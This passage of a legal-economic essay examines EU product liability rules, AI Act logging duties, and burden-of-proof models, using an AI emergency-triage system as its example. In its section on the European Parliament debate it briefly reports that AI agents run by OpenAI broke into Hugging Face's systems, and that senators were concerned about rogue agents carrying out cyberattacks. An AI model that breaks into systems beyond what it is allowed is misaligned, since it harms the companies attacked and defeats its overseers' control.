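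The recitals describe the first presumption as an incentive to disclose. It discourages developers from hiding logs, but like the withdrawn draft, it applies only to evidence they have. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, so Gladys Escola would have had little trouble with her claim against Coca-Cola's bottler.

The second presumption can apply to a developer that never built a logging function. According to the recitals, a product breaches safety requirements if it lacks the means to log its operation "as required under Union or national law". This is narrower than the Expert Group's rule, because another law must have required the logging.

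Article 10(4) is the provision written for opaque systems. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology. As an example of a complex causal link, they give one that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that proof would be excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain the system's characteristics. She must also show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely.

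The directive does not define "likely". If it means more than 50%, the effect will differ a lot between countries. Where courts usually require something like 75% certainty, a patient with a 60% case would lose under the ordinary rule and win under Article 10(4), unless the developer rebutted the presumption. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the provision would add little there.

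Article 10(4) might reward developers for simpler designs. A developer whose triage system adds up points for six named symptoms can reply that any competent expert could test it, so proof is not excessively difficult. A developer that uses a large neural network will find this harder to argue. The reward is limited, though, because even when proof is excessively difficult, the claimant must still show that a defect is likely.

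The developer can rebut every presumption, and it must also prove certain defences. For instance, it escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Test results from before the sale would help prove this. A file of literature reviews and expert opinions assembled mainly for lawyers would also help, but the patient would learn much less from it than from the test results.

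### The hospital case under the new rules

Suppose a German hospital buys the triage system in March 2027, the developer runs the software on its own servers, and the nurse sends the woman home in May. Her medical records and the low rating would probably make a claim against the developer plausible.

If the developer hands over the log, the patient's expert can rerun the case. Suppose testing shows that the system often misses heart attacks in women, and the court finds it defective. Untreated heart attacks are typical of that defect, so the court would presume causation under Article 10(3). The developer will say that the nurse made the decision, but under Article 13 a third party's contribution does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. The developer would have to seek a share of the money from the hospital under national law.

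If the developer has the log and withholds it, the court presumes a defect. The outcome is much less certain if the system never made a log. The patient would find it hard to show an obvious malfunction, since even a good triage system misses some heart attacks. Under Article 7, a court assessing a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This helps the patient, but it does not settle whether the system was defective. She could argue under Article 10(4) that the missing log makes proof excessively difficult, but she would still have to show that a defect is likely, which the missing log also makes harder. Error rates from other hospitals could help her show this, if anyone has recorded them.

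Only natural persons can claim under these rules, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. The recitals exclude claims based only on discrimination, privacy infringements or pure economic loss. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool, or a borrower turned down by a bank's model, would have to use other law.

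The directive also leaves out ordinary deployers such as the hospital. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer only if it develops a product for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's and puts it into service. A hospital that retrains the triage model on its own patients' data might count as a manufacturer. A hospital that only uses the system badly or throws away its logs faces a fault claim under national law. The withdrawn directive would have made such claims easier.

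### The AI Act's logging duties

For most AI systems, the AI Act is the law most likely to require logging. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients.

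These three duties relate to the Product Liability Directive quite differently.

| What happened to the log | Effect on the patient's claim against the developer |
|---|---|
| The developer has it and withholds it | The court presumes a defect |
| The system had no logging function, and the law required one | The court presumes a defect if it follows the recital |
| The system had no logging function, and no law required one | No automatic presumption |
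| The developer had the log and deleted it too early | Unclear; national rules on lost evidence may decide |
| The hospital deleted the log | Probably no presumption against the developer |

Article 12 concerns how the developer built the system, so it fits the presumption that applies when a product breaks safety requirements. Articles 19 and 26 concern what firms do with the logs afterwards, and a triage system that logs correctly does not become non-compliant because someone later deletes the logs. The presumption therefore supports the duty to build logging more clearly than the duty to keep the logs.

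Even for Article 12, a developer could object that logs record accidents rather than prevent them, so a logging requirement is not "intended to protect against the risk of the damage". The recital supports the opposite reading, but recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law and cannot override its articles. The patient's best reply is that Article 12 itself ties logging to identifying risks, but courts will have to settle the question.

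A developer could also comply with Article 12 and still leave the patient with too little evidence. The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. The developer of a triage system might record when the system ran and what errors occurred, and argue that the Act doesn't require it to store every input.

The retention period is a bigger problem. A patient has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable, and in principle she can sue up to ten years after the product reached the market. A firm that deletes its logs after six months may have complied with the AI Act and still have no logs left when she sues.

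The EU has also postponed these duties. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the start for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, describes, and the start for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate to 2 August 2028. A triage system that also counts as a medical device could fall under the later date. The Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026, so for about 12 to 20 months developers can sell high-risk systems without logging functions and not trigger the presumption through the AI Act. (The presumption can already apply where another law requires a recorder, as EU law does for new cars.)

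The delay will affect lawsuits long after it ends. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A triage system that a private hospital bought in mid-2027 could lawfully run without logs for years, and patients could bring claims over it until 2037.

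### National laws before the deadline

The directive does not apply directly, so each member state must pass its own law by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had draft legislation, and twelve that had not published a draft.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The law takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria had only a ministry draft five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026). Sweden will probably be about three weeks late, because a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*,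 2026).

A patient in a country that is late in adopting the directive into national law cannot rely on it directly against a private developer. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, but they cannot invent presumptions that contradict national law. The patient also has to check when the product reached the market, because the old rules still govern triage systems that hospitals already use. However, a substantial modification, including one made through an update or continuous learning, can make an old system count as a new product.

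National laws will differ on evidence, even though the directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order defendants to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's draft lets courts decide only how a defendant presents existing evidence, and bars them from using fines or bailiffs to enforce this. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden also use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may make the presumption in Article 10(4) easier to obtain. If these differences last, researchers could compare how developers keep records in these countries, although a firm that sells across the EU may prepare for the strictest court.

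The best sign so far of how firms might respond is the advice they get from lawyers. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) suggests that businesses keep detailed records and prepare for disclosure requests. Reed Smith recommends that firms find out where information on design, testing and updates is stored and how quickly they can collect and explain it. It also recommends contracts that secure access to information a firm may need to defend itself, which could lead developers to ask hospitals for their logs. These steps would make systems easier to inspect. But Reed Smith also tells firms to review how long they keep documents and to protect privileged legal analysis, and warns that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. Firms that follow this advice may keep better technical records while moving their frankest assessments to outside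 counsel.

Official data on this may never exist. The AI Liability Directive would have required the Commission to monitor how the directive's evidence rules worked, but it was withdrawn. The Product Liability Directive requires the Commission to publish an evaluation by December 2030 that covers the costs and benefits of the national laws that implement it and the availability of insurance. It does not require the Commission to study what developers record.

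### Trade secrets and small firms

A disclosure order could expose training methods or decision rules that a developer has spent years working out. To protect them, the European Union lets courts control who sees them. At a minimum, courts must be able to restrict access to documents, limit who attends hearings, and give people redacted versions. Requiring a plausible claim should also keep out competitors who only want the information.

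These measures answer much of the objection, but they limit how many people learn what the inspection finds. The patient's expert might discover why the system underrates heart attacks in women and then have to keep the details confidential, so other hospitals would learn only what the court put in a public judgment.

A trade secret may also prevent disclosure altogether. If a court decides that handing over the model would be disproportionate, the developer has not failed to disclose anything, so Article 10(2)(a) does not apply. Judges can be receptive to such arguments, as when American courts refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's source code. An EU claimant can still rely on Article 10(4), and her lack of access would support her argument that proof is excessively difficult.

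One objection is that legal risk and record-keeping cost small firms proportionally more. In a 2020 survey that the European Commission cites, liability was among the top three barriers to using AI. Among companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43% named liability, more than named any other external obstacle. The Commission replied that unclear law also hurts small firms, because they have no in-house lawyers to work out how courts in 27 countries might treat them. It estimated that clearer and more uniform rules on AI liability would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. That estimate mostly reflects savings from legal certainty and is little help in working out what logging costs a company with ten employees.

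In the Commission's consultation, which drew 233 responses, most business respondents considered strict liability disproportionate. Easing the burden of proof had more support, particularly among small and medium-sized businesses. But businesses warned against shifting the burden completely, which is partly why the Commission chose rebuttable presumptions.

The Product Liability Directive also contains a concession for small software makers. If a small company builds a triage model and a large one sells it as part of a hospital software package, Article 12(2) lets them agree that the large company will not reclaim from the small one any compensation it pays. An injured patient can still sue either company. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany and Slovakia left this rule out of their drafts, and that the German government considered it unnecessary because firms can already make such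 agreements under contract law.

This concession could weaken the incentive to build inspectable systems, since the small company designs the model and could add logging most easily. If the large company expects to pay for every defect, it has good reason to demand logs in the same contract, but it has to know enough about the model to ask for the right ones.

### Discovery and safe harbours in the United States

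American claimants start with broader access to evidence. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can request any relevant, unprivileged information if the request is proportionate to the needs of the case. If the other side disobeys a court order to hand it over, Rule 37(b) allows the judge to treat the disputed facts as established. The EU's presumption against a defendant who refuses disclosure has a similar effect, but it is mandatory, whereas an American judge may choose a milder sanction. The EU rules are a bigger change for countries where parties traditionally had little right to each other's documents. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes beyond the country's existing rules.

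Some American states have used presumptions and defences in the opposite direction, to protect firms that document how they manage risk. Colorado's 2024 statute required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The court would presume that a firm had used reasonable care if it had complied with the statute's specific duties, which for deployers included a risk management programme and impact assessments. A firm could also defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation and followed a recognised framework, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Colorado's legislators postponed the law in 2025 and have continued to rework it, so the 2024 text shows how such a presumption works but may not reflect the rules that firms in Colorado now face.

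The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain harmful intentions. A firm has a defence if it found the violation through testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised framework such as NIST's.

Only the state attorney general can enforce either statute, so neither the presumption nor the defence would arise in the chest-pain patient's lawsuit. Both protect firms that can show they followed a process. That can be useful, because a firm that tests for discrimination may find it. But a hospital with a complete set of impact assessments would get most of the legal protection even if it had no record of what its system did on a particular evening. These safe harbours seem more likely than the other rules in this section to produce defensive documentation.

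In autumn 2026, US senators from both parties proposed making developers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that liability would give companies more incentive to combat cyberattacks by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that go rogue. Whether it would also lead companies to keep better records depends on who has to prove what an agent did.

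### The dispute in the European Parliament

The same incidents revived the argument over the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 22 October, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over liability in a European Parliament debate.

Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak argued that AI companies should be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. If a phone charger explodes, she said, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested something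 similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led the Parliament's work on the package that delayed parts of the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The centre-right holds that Europe needs less regulation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also said repeatedly that the Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents. The division does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss is among those who see gaps in the law and has criticised how the Commission enforces the Act.

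Kokalari's argument is reasonable on prevention, since a second set of rules adds cost and the first is not yet fully in force. It is weaker on compensation, because the AI Act lets authorities fine companies but does not compensate victims or give them access to the logs it requires. The Product Liability Directive fills that gap for some injured people but not for a hacked company, because only natural persons can claim under it.

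The Socialists and Greens, however, would not get what they want by reviving the 2022 text. A business could have used it against a careless developer, but the right to disclosure covered only high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them, and a general-purpose model under test would probably not qualify. A hacked company might have obtained the presumption of causation by showing that the causal link was excessively difficult to prove, but it would first have had to prove that the developer was careless, without any right under the directive to see the agent's logs.

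## Economic models of who should carry the burden

The EU directive leaves the burden with the injured person but shifts parts of it to the defendant when proof becomes too hard. Economists have tried to work out when this is worthwhile, mostly using examples about surgeons and motorists. Their answers differ, partly because some want to make lawsuits cheaper and others want to make people more careful.

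### Keeping lawsuits cheap

In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier ask which assignment of the burden costs least. In their model, a claimant says that a defendant was careless, and the court relies on the two of them for evidence. Hay and Spier assume that both sides have access to the evidence and know what it contains, and that it would convince the court. They also assume that the court sees all of the evidence or none, because if one side quoted selectively, the other would supply the rest. Presenting the evidence costs less than losing the case in the model, which initially leaves out settlement.

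Under these assumptions, only the party with the burden of proof presents evidence. If the claimant has the burden, she presents the evidence when it shows carelessness and otherwise loses. The defendant never presents any, because evidence of carelessness would hurt the defense and evidence of care isn't needed to win. If the defendant has the burden, careful defendants present their evidence and win, while careless ones stay silent and lose. The right party wins under both rules, so the choice of rule affects only how much the parties spend on proof.

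Hay and Spier analyze the burden of production, and they stress that it does not depend on the standard of proof. Suppose an undisputed video shows what happened, both sides have seen it, and everyone expects the claimant to win if nobody plays it in court. If the defendant does not play it, the court can safely conclude that the video shows carelessness, whether the court requires 1% or 99% certainty.

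To keep spending low, the claimant should carry the burden when

*chance of a breach × claimant's cost of proof < chance of compliance × defendant's cost of proof.*

Each side of the inequality is the average amount spent on proof under one of the two burden-of-proof rules. The probabilities are the court's estimates before it hears the evidence, based on how often people break the rule and what the court already knows about the case. An instrument left inside a patient is a strong sign of carelessness, because careful surgeons almost never leave one. A failed operation is a much weaker sign if the operation often fails even when the surgeon is careful.

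Hay and Spier illustrate the rule with people who comply 90% of the time and claimants whose costs are 1.5 times the defendant's. The claimant's side of the inequality is then 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, and the defendant's is 0.9, before either is multiplied by how likely a breach or compliance was to produce what the court has seen. Since 0.9 is six times 0.15, the claimant should keep the burden unless a breach is six times likelier than compliance to produce it. The threshold falls quickly as the claimant's costs rise:

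| Claimant's cost ÷ defendant's cost | The burden moves once a breach is this many times as likely as compliance to produce what the court sees |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 |
| 18 | 0.5 |

The chest-pain patient might have to spend $90,000 on motions and experts to prove something that the developer could show by exporting a log for $5,000, a ratio of 18. At that ratio, she should keep the burden only if what the court sees is less than half as likely to happen with a careless developer as with a careful one. The accident would have to be evidence that the developer was careful, which is rare. If careful triage systems miss 2% of heart attacks and careless ones miss 6%, a missed heart attack is three times as likely with a careless system, so the burden should move to the developer once her costs are more than three times the developer's.

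These costs include disclosure. A claimant who cannot tell which files matter has to search all of them, since she has no reason to believe a defendant who says a file is useless. For similar reasons, American law already makes taxpayers carry the burden in tax court when the government says they have underpaid, and makes people who store other people's goods explain any damage.

The economic model gives a stronger case for moving the burden when a system is secret than when it is opaque. If the developer of the end-to-end delivery drone cannot interpret its own system either, both sides need expensive experts. If proof would cost the developer $60,000 and the claimant $90,000, the ratio is back to 1.5, and the claimant probably keeps the burden. Courts that applied the formula to each developer's actual costs would therefore give the burden to developers with good logs and spare those that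 made their systems hard to explain. Courts could avoid this by asking what proof would have cost a developer with sensible records.

### Settlement and weak claims

Most lawsuits never reach a verdict, which matters a good deal for who should carry the burden. *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, a companion article by Hay, begins with an argument that the defendant normally should. If both sides know whether a claim is valid and every case goes to trial, nobody has a reason to bring an invalid claim. All the claims in court are then valid, so requiring claimants to prove them wastes money. If defendants carried the burden, they would have no helpful evidence to present, and claimants would win at no cost.

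This argument fails when claimants are unsure of their case. Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% chance of being right, each claim is worth $100,000, and proof costs $25,000 a case. If the patients carry the burden, none sues, because the expected award of $20,000 is less than the cost of proof, and the 20 with valid claims get nothing. If the developer carries it, and suing is nearly free, all 100 sue. The developer pays $2 million to the 20 with valid claims and spends another $2 million proving that the other 80 are wrong. If good logs cut the developer's cost of proof to $2,000 a case, it would spend only $160,000 on the 80 invalid claims.

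The argument also fails when the parties can settle. If the developer carries the burden, it will pay up to $25,000 to settle a claim that both sides know is worthless, because winning in court would cost that much. Hay assumes that the parties split the difference, so the claimant receives $12,500. Sanchirico's *The Burden of Proof* starts from the related problem that claimants can trigger an expensive process without initially bearing all of its costs.

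A claimant who carries the burden loses money on a valid claim for the same reason. She will accept anything above $75,000, the developer will pay anything below $100,000, and they settle for $87,500. If the developer could push her cost of proof up to $60,000, they would settle for $70,000, and if her cost passed $100,000 she would have no credible threat to go to court at all. So while the claimant carries the burden, a developer that expects valid claims gains by making its system expensive for her to inspect. Moving the burden removes that gain and gives the developer a reason to make its own proof cheap. (Cheap proof for the developer is not the same as an inspectable system. A certificate that courts readily accept might do just as well.)

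Hay finds that the case for placing the burden on a party is weaker when that party is more likely to be right, would have to spend more to prove its case, has more at stake, or would be the victim of a mistake that does more harm to society. For AI these factors can conflict. The developer can often produce evidence at lower cost, which favours moving the burden to it. But it may also have far more at stake than one patient's compensation, which favours leaving the burden with the patient, because a loss could damage the developer's reputation or settle an issue against it in later lawsuits. Hay's default is that claimants should carry the burden, since only a small share of all possible disputes involve a valid claim. He does not think courts can measure the factors precisely.

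### Whether the burden makes anyone more careful

In the analysis so far, moving the burden changes how much the parties spend but not how many people get hurt. Hay and Spier show in their appendix that, under their assumptions, the burden does not affect whether the defendant takes care.

Suppose the developer of the triage system can spend $60,000 on testing it with more women. The tests cut the chance of a $1 million injury from 10% to 2%, which prevents $80,000 of expected harm, so they are worth running. Proving in court whether the developer ran them costs either side $100,000. If the patient carries the burden, skipping the tests costs the developer an expected $100,000 in compensation, and running them costs $60,000. If the developer carries the burden, running the tests costs $62,000, because there is a 2% chance that a patient is injured anyway and the developer has to prove it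 was careful. The developer therefore runs the tests under both rules.

Let *k* be the cost of care, *p* the chance of an accident with care, *q* the chance without it, *j* the victim's loss and *c* the cost of proof. The defendant takes care if *k* < *qj* when the claimant carries the burden, and if *k* + *pc* < *qj* when the defendant does. Suppose care is efficient, so that *k* < (*q* − *p*)*j*, and proof is cheap, so that *c* < *j*. Then *k* + *pc* < (*q* − *p*)*j* + *pj* = *qj*, so the defendant takes care whoever carries the burden.

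Hay and Spier do not say how often this result holds in practice. For AI, the least realistic assumption is that both sides have the evidence. Suppose the patient could prove that the developer skipped the tests in only 20% of cases. Skipping them would then save the developer $60,000 and cost it an expected $20,000. Testing would be worthwhile for the developer only if the patient could prove her claim in more than 60% of cases. Moving the burden to the developer would restore the incentive to test, since a developer that skipped the tests could not prove that it had run them.

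The developer would have an incentive to run the tests even if it could not prove that it had run them. It would then pay for every injury, whether or not it had been careful, so its costs would be $80,000 if it tested and $100,000 if it did not. Being able to prove the testing would save it another $18,000, although the model does not address whether a firm would create that proof.

Assuming that proof is cheap is safer for a $1 million injury than for smaller ones. An applicant might lose $20,000 because a screening tool treated her unfairly, and need $50,000 of expert work to show it. If she carries the burden of proof, the employer has little to fear from a lawsuit by her alone. If the employer carries it, paying her would cost less than proving that the tool was fair.

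The last assumption is that the court requires a sensible amount of care. Suppose it required $99,000 of testing to prevent the same $80,000 of harm. The developer would comply if the patient carried the burden, because $99,000 is still less than $100,000. If the developer carried the burden, compliance would cost $101,000, so it would skip the tests. But the burden changes the developer's decision only within a narrow range of testing costs, and tests in that range cost more than the harm they prevent. This objection therefore matters less than the patient's lack of evidence.

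### The case for leaving the burden with the opponent

*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) treats lawsuits mainly as a way to influence what people do before any dispute. Its main finding is that a factual dispute about one party's conduct affects that conduct most when the other party carries the burden of proof. By this reasoning, if the goal is to make developers careful, the patient should have to prove that the developer was careless.

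A good deal of existing law fits this, even though it sounds backwards. In tort law, the claimant has to prove the defendant's negligence, while the defendant typically has to prove that the claimant was careless too. In contract law, each side has to prove that the other failed to perform. A theory that claimants carry the burden simply because they started the lawsuit would not predict that defendants sometimes carry it.

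The testing example contains a mechanism that would produce this result. A careful developer that carries the burden must still pay for proof whenever an accident happens, which slightly reduces its incentive to be careful. Skipping the tests costs the developer $100,000 under either rule. Running them leads to no legal costs if the patient carries the burden and an expected $2,000 if the developer does. The legal incentive to run the tests is therefore $100,000 when the patient carries the burden and $98,000 when the developer does. The gap widens if accidents are common even with good care. If careful testing cut the chance of injury only to 8%, the incentive for a developer that carries the burden would be $92,000.

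This need not contradict Hay and Spier. Sanchirico asks which rule creates the larger incentive, while Hay and Spier ask whether the incentive is large enough to make efficient care worthwhile. Both $98,000 and $100,000 are enough, since the tests cost $60,000.

In this example, though, leaving the burden with the patient creates the stronger incentive only if she can prove carelessness in more than 98% of cases. If she succeeds in 20%, the incentive is only $20,000, against $98,000 if the developer carries the burden and can prove its care. A higher cost of proof for the developer lowers the threshold, but not by much. Even at $800,000 a case, she would need to succeed in 84% of cases.

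This argument for leaving the burden in place is weakest for claimants who cannot get evidence, and they are the ones for whom people most want to move it. The argument is also a reason to try disclosure first. If a court order gave the patient the test records, she could keep the burden and the developer would have nearly the full incentive to be careful. The EU's directive works roughly this way, although disclosure does not help her if the records never existed.

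### What silence means

The models so far assume that everyone knows whether a party has evidence. In real lawsuits, the court often cannot tell whether a silent party has no evidence or is hiding it. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) models this problem and looks for the rule that gives defendants the strongest incentive to take care.

In the model, both sides always have a basic file on the case. Each side also has, with some probability, a second file that it can withhold. For the triage system, the basic file might be the medical record and the low rating, and the second file might be the developer's test results. The court has to decide what to conclude when neither side produces the second file.

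Demougin and Fluet work through an example in which the first file slightly favours the defendant, because carelessness is only 0.90 times as likely as care to produce it. If the defendant has the second file 80% of the time and the claimant has it 60% of the time, the defendant's silence counts against the defendant, raising the ratio to about 1.15, and the defendant should lose. If the two probabilities are reversed, the ratio falls to 0.65 and the claimant should lose. The burden therefore tends to fall on the better-informed party. If the defendant had the file 95% of the time and the claimant 5%, which is closer to the situation with most AI systems, the same formula would give a ratio of about 1.65.

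But if both sides have the second file only 5% of the time, the ratio goes back to 0.90 and the defendant wins. A court using this rule would learn very little from the silence of a developer known to keep no records, and would leave the burden with the patient. This is a serious limitation for AI, because the developer decides how likely it is to have the file. Demougin and Fluet acknowledge that the parties would behave differently if they had to invest in uncovering evidence.

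They also show that courts can get stuck with the wrong presumption. Suppose everyone expects a developer who produces no test results to lose. Developers with good results will then produce them, so the silent ones are mostly those with bad results or none, and the presumption against them is reasonable. Suppose instead that everyone expects the patient to lose on the basic file alone. Developers then have no reason to produce anything, so their silence means little, and the court is right not to hold it against them. Each expectation leads developers to behave in a way that justifies it, so a court may remain stuck with the worse one even if it weighs the evidence correctly. A legislature or a higher court can fix this by setting the presumption that trial courts must use. This may be the best economic argument for writing presumptions into law, as the EU has done, instead of leaving judges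 to develop them.

Such a rule has to cover many different cases, so it will sometimes put the burden on the wrong party. Demougin and Fluet find that a more active judge could do better by announcing during the case how the court will rule if nobody produces more evidence. German judges can already warn a party that it is likely to lose without more convincing evidence, and the warning goes into the record. In the German hospital case, a judge might use such a warning to get the developer to produce its test results.

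Placing the burden on a well-informed claimant is much cheaper than having the court investigate. Hay and Spier point out that a court that gathers its own evidence pays for it in every case, because it does not know beforehand what it will find, whereas the claimant pays only when she is right. If 10% of claims are valid and proof costs the claimant $90,000, the average is $9,000 a case. A court-appointed expert would have to cost less than that to save money, which seems unlikely for a complicated AI system. But if the claimant cannot get the evidence, the $9,000 option is not available.

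### How strong the proof should be

Economists often use "burden of proof" for both who has to prove something and how much proof is enough. Lawyers call the second the standard of proof. Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, criticises earlier models for considering only people who are deciding whether to do something harmful. Weaker proof requirements also discourage some people from useful activities, because a court might hold them liable by mistake, and those models leave this effect out.

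Suppose a careful developer would earn $40,000 by selling its triage system to small hospitals, where the system would spare patients $300,000 of harm. If a low standard of proof creates a 5% chance that the developer will wrongly have to pay $1 million, its expected liability is $50,000, so it doesn't sell. A higher standard that cut the chance to 1% would reduce the expected liability to $10,000 and make selling worthwhile, but it would also let a larger number of careless developers escape liability.

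Kaplow finds that the best rule differs greatly from the usual more-likely-than-not standard, and from any other rule based only on the probability of guilt. If two developers are each 60% likely to have been careless, it could still make sense to hold only one liable, because liability might drive useful products off the market in the other's industry but have little effect in the first's. His longer article, *Burden of Proof*, frames the problem as choosing an "evidence threshold". Judges would find it hard to choose that threshold case by case, since they would need to know about products that nobody ever sold. The argument is more useful to legislators, and it gives them a reason to care about records, because a lower standard of proof deters fewer careful developers when logs let them reliably clear themselves.

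### Reversing the burden or imposing strict liability

A legislator who wants to help patients could reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer must prove it was careful, or impose strict liability, so that the developer pays for injuries even if it was careful. The two rules have much the same result if the developer cannot prove its care. Otherwise they differ in what a careful developer pays. In the testing example, a careful developer spends $62,000 under the reversed burden, including $2,000 for proof. It spends $80,000 under strict liability because it also pays for the injuries that testing does not prevent. A careless developer pays $100,000 under either rule, so both make testing worthwhile.

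The $18,000 difference affects how many products developers sell. Parisi and Frezza note that some jurisdictions already presume defendants negligent in specific kinds of cases, and they examine how the choice of rule affects activity levels as well as care. Suppose a triage system would bring its developer $70,000 and benefit nobody else. Testing and the remaining injuries would cost society $80,000, so the system is not worth selling. The developer would still sell it under a reversed burden, but not under strict liability. If patients also gained $50,000 that the developer could not charge for, the system would be worth selling, but strict liability would keep it off the market.

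A reversed burden looks better than strict liability when a product has large benefits for people who do not pay the developer and careful developers can prove their care cheaply. It also makes careful developers show a court what they did. Strict liability looks better when proof would cost nearly as much as the injury, because reversing the burden would then mostly add the legal fees of a trial about carelessness to what the developer ends up paying.

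### Why the models disagree

If the developer can prove its care cheaply and the patient can prove almost nothing, Hay and Spier's formula puts the burden on the developer because that is cheaper, and Demougin and Fluet's rule does the same because the developer's silence is informative. Sanchirico's finding supports putting the burden on the patient, but the advantage of doing so disappears in the testing example when the patient cannot get evidence. Much of the disagreement in AI cases therefore depends on how well disclosure works.

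A second disagreement, which would remain even if everyone had the evidence, is about whether the court should start from how often people obey the law. Hay and Spier let it do so, and because they assume that 90% of people obey, the claimant usually keeps the burden. Demougin and Fluet want the court to start from even odds instead, because they aim to reward each defendant's own care rather than to minimise mistakes. Even odds would cut the threshold in Hay and Spier's example from six to two-thirds, so an accident that was equally likely with or without care would be enough to move the burden. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many AI developers are careful, so a court that assumed 90% would be using a number that Hay and Spier chose to illustrate their arithmetic.

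In all these models, the party with the burden also decides whether proof is worth the money. Szalai (2012), citing the Hungarian authors Farkas and Kengyel, points out that a burden of proof is not a duty to prove anything, and failing to meet it is not a breach of the law. A developer that carries the burden can therefore choose to lose rather than explain its system, and it often will when the claim is small and the explanation is expensive.

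## Economic models of whether a firm creates evidence

Hay and Spier assume that the evidence in a case already exists, but an AI developer often decides whether it will exist long before anyone gets hurt. Several economic models help explain that decision, although most were not written with software in mind.

### What a log is worth

The numbers in this illustration are invented. For every 1,000 patients who go through a triage system, one suffers an injury valued at €100,000. A defect in the system causes 40% of these injuries, and the other 60% happen by chance when the system has no defect. A log costs €20,000 per 1,000 patients and always shows whether a defect caused the injury. Every injured patient sues, the developer is liable only for injuries caused by defects, and without a log nobody can prove whether a defect was the cause.

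| Who carries the burden of proof | Developer's expected cost without a log | Developer's expected cost with a log |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | €0 | €60,000 |
| The developer | €100,000 | €60,000 |

A developer that keeps a log expects to pay €60,000 whichever side carries the burden of proof, because logging costs €20,000 and the developer pays €100,000 in 40% of cases. Without a log, it expects to pay nothing if the patient carries the burden and €100,000 if the developer does. Logging therefore leaves the developer €60,000 worse off under the first rule and €40,000 better off under the second.

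Let *V* be the compensation for an injury, *d* the share of injuries that a defect caused, and *K* the cost of logging per injury. When the patient carries the burden, logging costs the developer an extra *K* + *dV*, so it has no reason to log for a lawsuit. When the developer carries the burden, logging saves it money if *K* < (1 − *d*)*V*.

The condition shows when moving the burden would fail to make a developer keep logs. A developer with a very bad product has little use for a log, and in this example it would stop logging if defects caused more than 80% of the injuries. Rare injuries are also a problem, because the developer has to log every patient to have a record of the one who sues. If the system injured one patient in 5,000, logging would cost €100,000 per injury, and the developer would prefer to lose the case. Logging would also cost the developer more than it saves if fewer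 than a third of injured patients sued. A legal duty to log doesn't depend on these calculations in the same way, although a developer might weigh the fine against the cost of logging.

Developers also keep logs for their own use. Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence, Procedure, and the Upside of Cognitive Error*, points out that the notes people make to compensate for their limited mental capacity are an important source of evidence. Debugging logs serve a similar purpose for engineers. If they save the developer €25,000 in engineering time, it will create them even if nobody ever sues. But if the patient carries the burden of proof, keeping the logs after the engineers have finished with them exposes the developer to an expected €40,000 in compensation, so it would do better to delete them after a month. The burden of proof therefore affects how long such a developer keeps its logs more than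 whether it creates them.

### Paying with or without a defect

If the developer must pay for every injury, whether or not there was a defect, it pays €100,000 without a log and €120,000 with one. The log no longer has any value as proof, because nothing in it can change the verdict.
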